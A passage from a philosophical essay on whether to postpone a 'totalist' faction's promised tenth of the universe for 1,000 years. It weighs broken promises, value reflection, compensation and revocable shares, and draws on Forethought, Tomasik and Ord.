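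The same technology could make the exclusion permanent. Forethought expects that people will one day be able to edit their own beliefs and preferences, and that some communities may pressure their members to adopt an unshakeable abhorrence of views the community condemns. They could also design their successors to share it. If the others made themselves abhor totalism in this way during the wait, they would still hold the review promised for year 1,000, but they would have decided its result centuries earlier.

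Shortening the wait might help less than the table suggests. At a constant rate of one in 100,000 a year, a 100-year wait has a tenth of the risk of a 1,000-year one. But Forethought expects roughly a third of the variance in how valuable the future could be to disappear this century. If so, much of the danger to the totalists may come in the first few decades.

Even if the others keep their word, the totalists may get worse terms later if the parties haven't fixed the size of the share in advance. Forethought suggests that people who bargain today might be content with ordinary goods, but that once they are very rich they may want every additional resource as much as the last. The totalists would then face much tougher competition for distant galaxies. Tomasik, however, advises movements that expect to grow not to settle too early for too little. He also warns that holding out can backfire,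 citing the online discount company Groupon, which turned down a $5.75 billion offer from Google in 2010 and was worth less than that on the stock market by 2012. A small totalist movement would have to guess whether its bargaining power was growing or shrinking.

### What a wait could reveal

The case for postponing also depends on $a$, the chance that people learn what they need to know in time. I. J. Good showed in 1967 that, under broad conditions, free evidence about the world can't lower a rational agent's expected utility. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) proves a similar result for agents who are unsure of their own values. It finds that acting before refining those values can be strictly worse than refining them first. In a standard model of bargaining, every party can also expect to benefit from refinement.

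This is a good reason to think that reflection has some value, but it isn't enough to show that $a$ is above 9%. Whether $a$ is that high depends on how well people actually think and on what they are trying to find out.

If a group claims to want art but really wants to torture simulated minds, 1,000 years of observation might well expose it. The totalists, however, openly want enormous numbers of barely happy minds, and the dispute is about whether such minds make the universe better.

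More thinking may not lead to agreement on questions like that. Forethought compares moral reflection to people walking away from the same spot. After ten metres they must still be close together, but after 100 miles they could be very far apart. With superintelligent help, each person might run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting millions of years, and still reach different conclusions from everyone else.

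Forethought also notes that past moral progress often came from mistreated groups speaking up for themselves, which people who don't exist can't do. In the totalists' case, the people whose lives are in dispute would be missing from the debate for all 1,000 years.

The wait might change the totalists instead. The Mormon Church long endorsed polygamy, but the United States government pressed it hard to end the practice. In 1890 its president announced a divine revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. A group that wants a tenth of the universe would be under similar pressure. If its members really changed their minds, the others would have avoided a harm they feared. But totalists who only pretended to change would look much the same from outside. The pressure might also lead a deserving system to give up the values that made it worth admitting.

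### A tiny fraction of an immense good

Someone might object that a small fraction of an immense good is still immense. On Tarsney's cautious assumption of 300 million people per star, a galaxy of 100 billion stars could support 30 billion billion people at once. The totalists lose more than 300 galaxies by waiting 1,000 years, and calling that loss negligible seems callous.

Ord's argument about relative scale applies here too, because the gains from waiting, such as a better chance of a successful launch, grow with the number of galaxies just as the loss does.

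The harm from admitting an abhorrent system also grows with the number of galaxies at stake. If the universe were a million times smaller, $V$ and $H$ would both shrink by the same factor, and the needed $a$ would stay the same. Anyone troubled by the loss of 300 galaxies should be far more troubled by a 1% risk to nearly 2 billion of them, or by a 10% chance of handing them to people who would make them terrible. If the promise were perfectly safe, a one-in-600,000 chance of exposing an abhorrent system would be enough to justify the wait.

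The objection does hold against delays that have no comparable benefit. If the others only wanted to avoid an awkward political argument, or disliked having totalists as neighbours, that would not come close to justifying the loss of 300 galaxies.

### Wrongs that don't depend on the number of galaxies

A different objection is that excluding people wrongs them, however little they lose. A government that took away somebody's right to vote in one election couldn't excuse itself by showing that one vote is a small fraction of a lifetime's votes.

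Tomasik comes close to this objection when he notes that most people's ideas of fairness and democracy give everyone an equal say. But he thinks that in real compromises, stronger groups get more of what they want. If he is right, a weak group like the totalists has little to rely on except other people's sense of fairness, so it matters more that others take the objection seriously.

The best reply is that the others can postpone a group's share without excluding it from decisions about the delay. They could give the totalists reasons for the wait, let them vote on its terms, and fix a date for the decision. Courts have similar duties to suspects held before trial, and they can meet those duties without releasing every suspect immediately.

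The others could also compensate the totalists for the risk. If $r$ is 1%, raising the promised share from 10% to 10.1% of the universe restores its expected size. If $r$ is 20%, the promised share would have to be 12.5%. The larger share may not make up for the insult of being the only group that has to wait.

It's also unclear whether anyone has a right to nearly 2 billion galaxies. Withholding empty galaxies seems less serious than taking away a vote. But the others would be taking the remaining nine tenths with no better claim to it, so the unequal treatment would still need a justification. Making everyone wait avoids this problem. The objection therefore seems strong if only the totalists have to wait, and much weaker if everyone does.

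### Shares that the others could take back

The formula assumes that nobody can revoke a share. If the others could revoke one, they would also lose few resources by wrongly admitting a system for 1,000 years, and the argument that a delay loses only a tiny fraction would support admitting the totalists now as much as making them wait.

Let $k$ be the chance that the others could take the share back after discovering their mistake. If they could do so before much harm occurred, postponing would save only

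$$(1-q)Ha(1-k).$$

With the earlier figures and $r$ at 1%, postponing is better only if $a$ is above 9%. A 90% chance of successful revocation raises that threshold to 90%, and with a 99% chance, postponing can't be better whatever the value of $a$.

One reply is that $k$ is probably low. By year 1,000, the group could have settled the nearby stars and have probes on their way to distant galaxies. If defence is easier than attack, the group might be impossible to remove.

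A technology that made revocation reliable would probably make promises more reliable too, since an enforcer that could evict one group could also hold a place for another. If such an enforcer raised $k$ to 99% and cut $r$ from 1% to 0.01%, the required $a$ would return to about 9%, but the cost and the saving would both be a hundred times smaller, so a wrong choice would matter much less.

The other reply is that revoking a share doesn't undo the harm done in the meantime. A cruel group that held a million stars, with 300 million miserable people around each, would have 300 trillion victims at a time. Ord estimates that the affectable universe has at least $10^{21}$ stars, so a million stars are at most one part in $10^{14}$ of a tenth share. Anyone who dismisses the totalists' 300 lost galaxies only because of their relative size would have to dismiss these victims as well. But the victims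 would be real people who suffered, whereas nobody would ever have lived in the lost galaxies. Someone who thinks that exclusion wrongs people regardless of the numbers should give these victims at least as much weight.

This reply works well against admitting a cruel group, but not against admitting the totalists. Their minds would be barely happy, so each life would be slightly good for the person living it. On a critical-level view, such lives make the universe worse even though they have no obvious victims.

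The others could therefore give the totalists a few star systems as a trial and keep the rest of the totalists' tenth in reserve. The new minds could take part in the debate and say whether they were glad to exist. Their answers might be weak evidence, because, as Forethought warns, designers could make digital minds that never complain. If the trial went badly, the others would have to decide what to do with billions of people who wanted to go on living.
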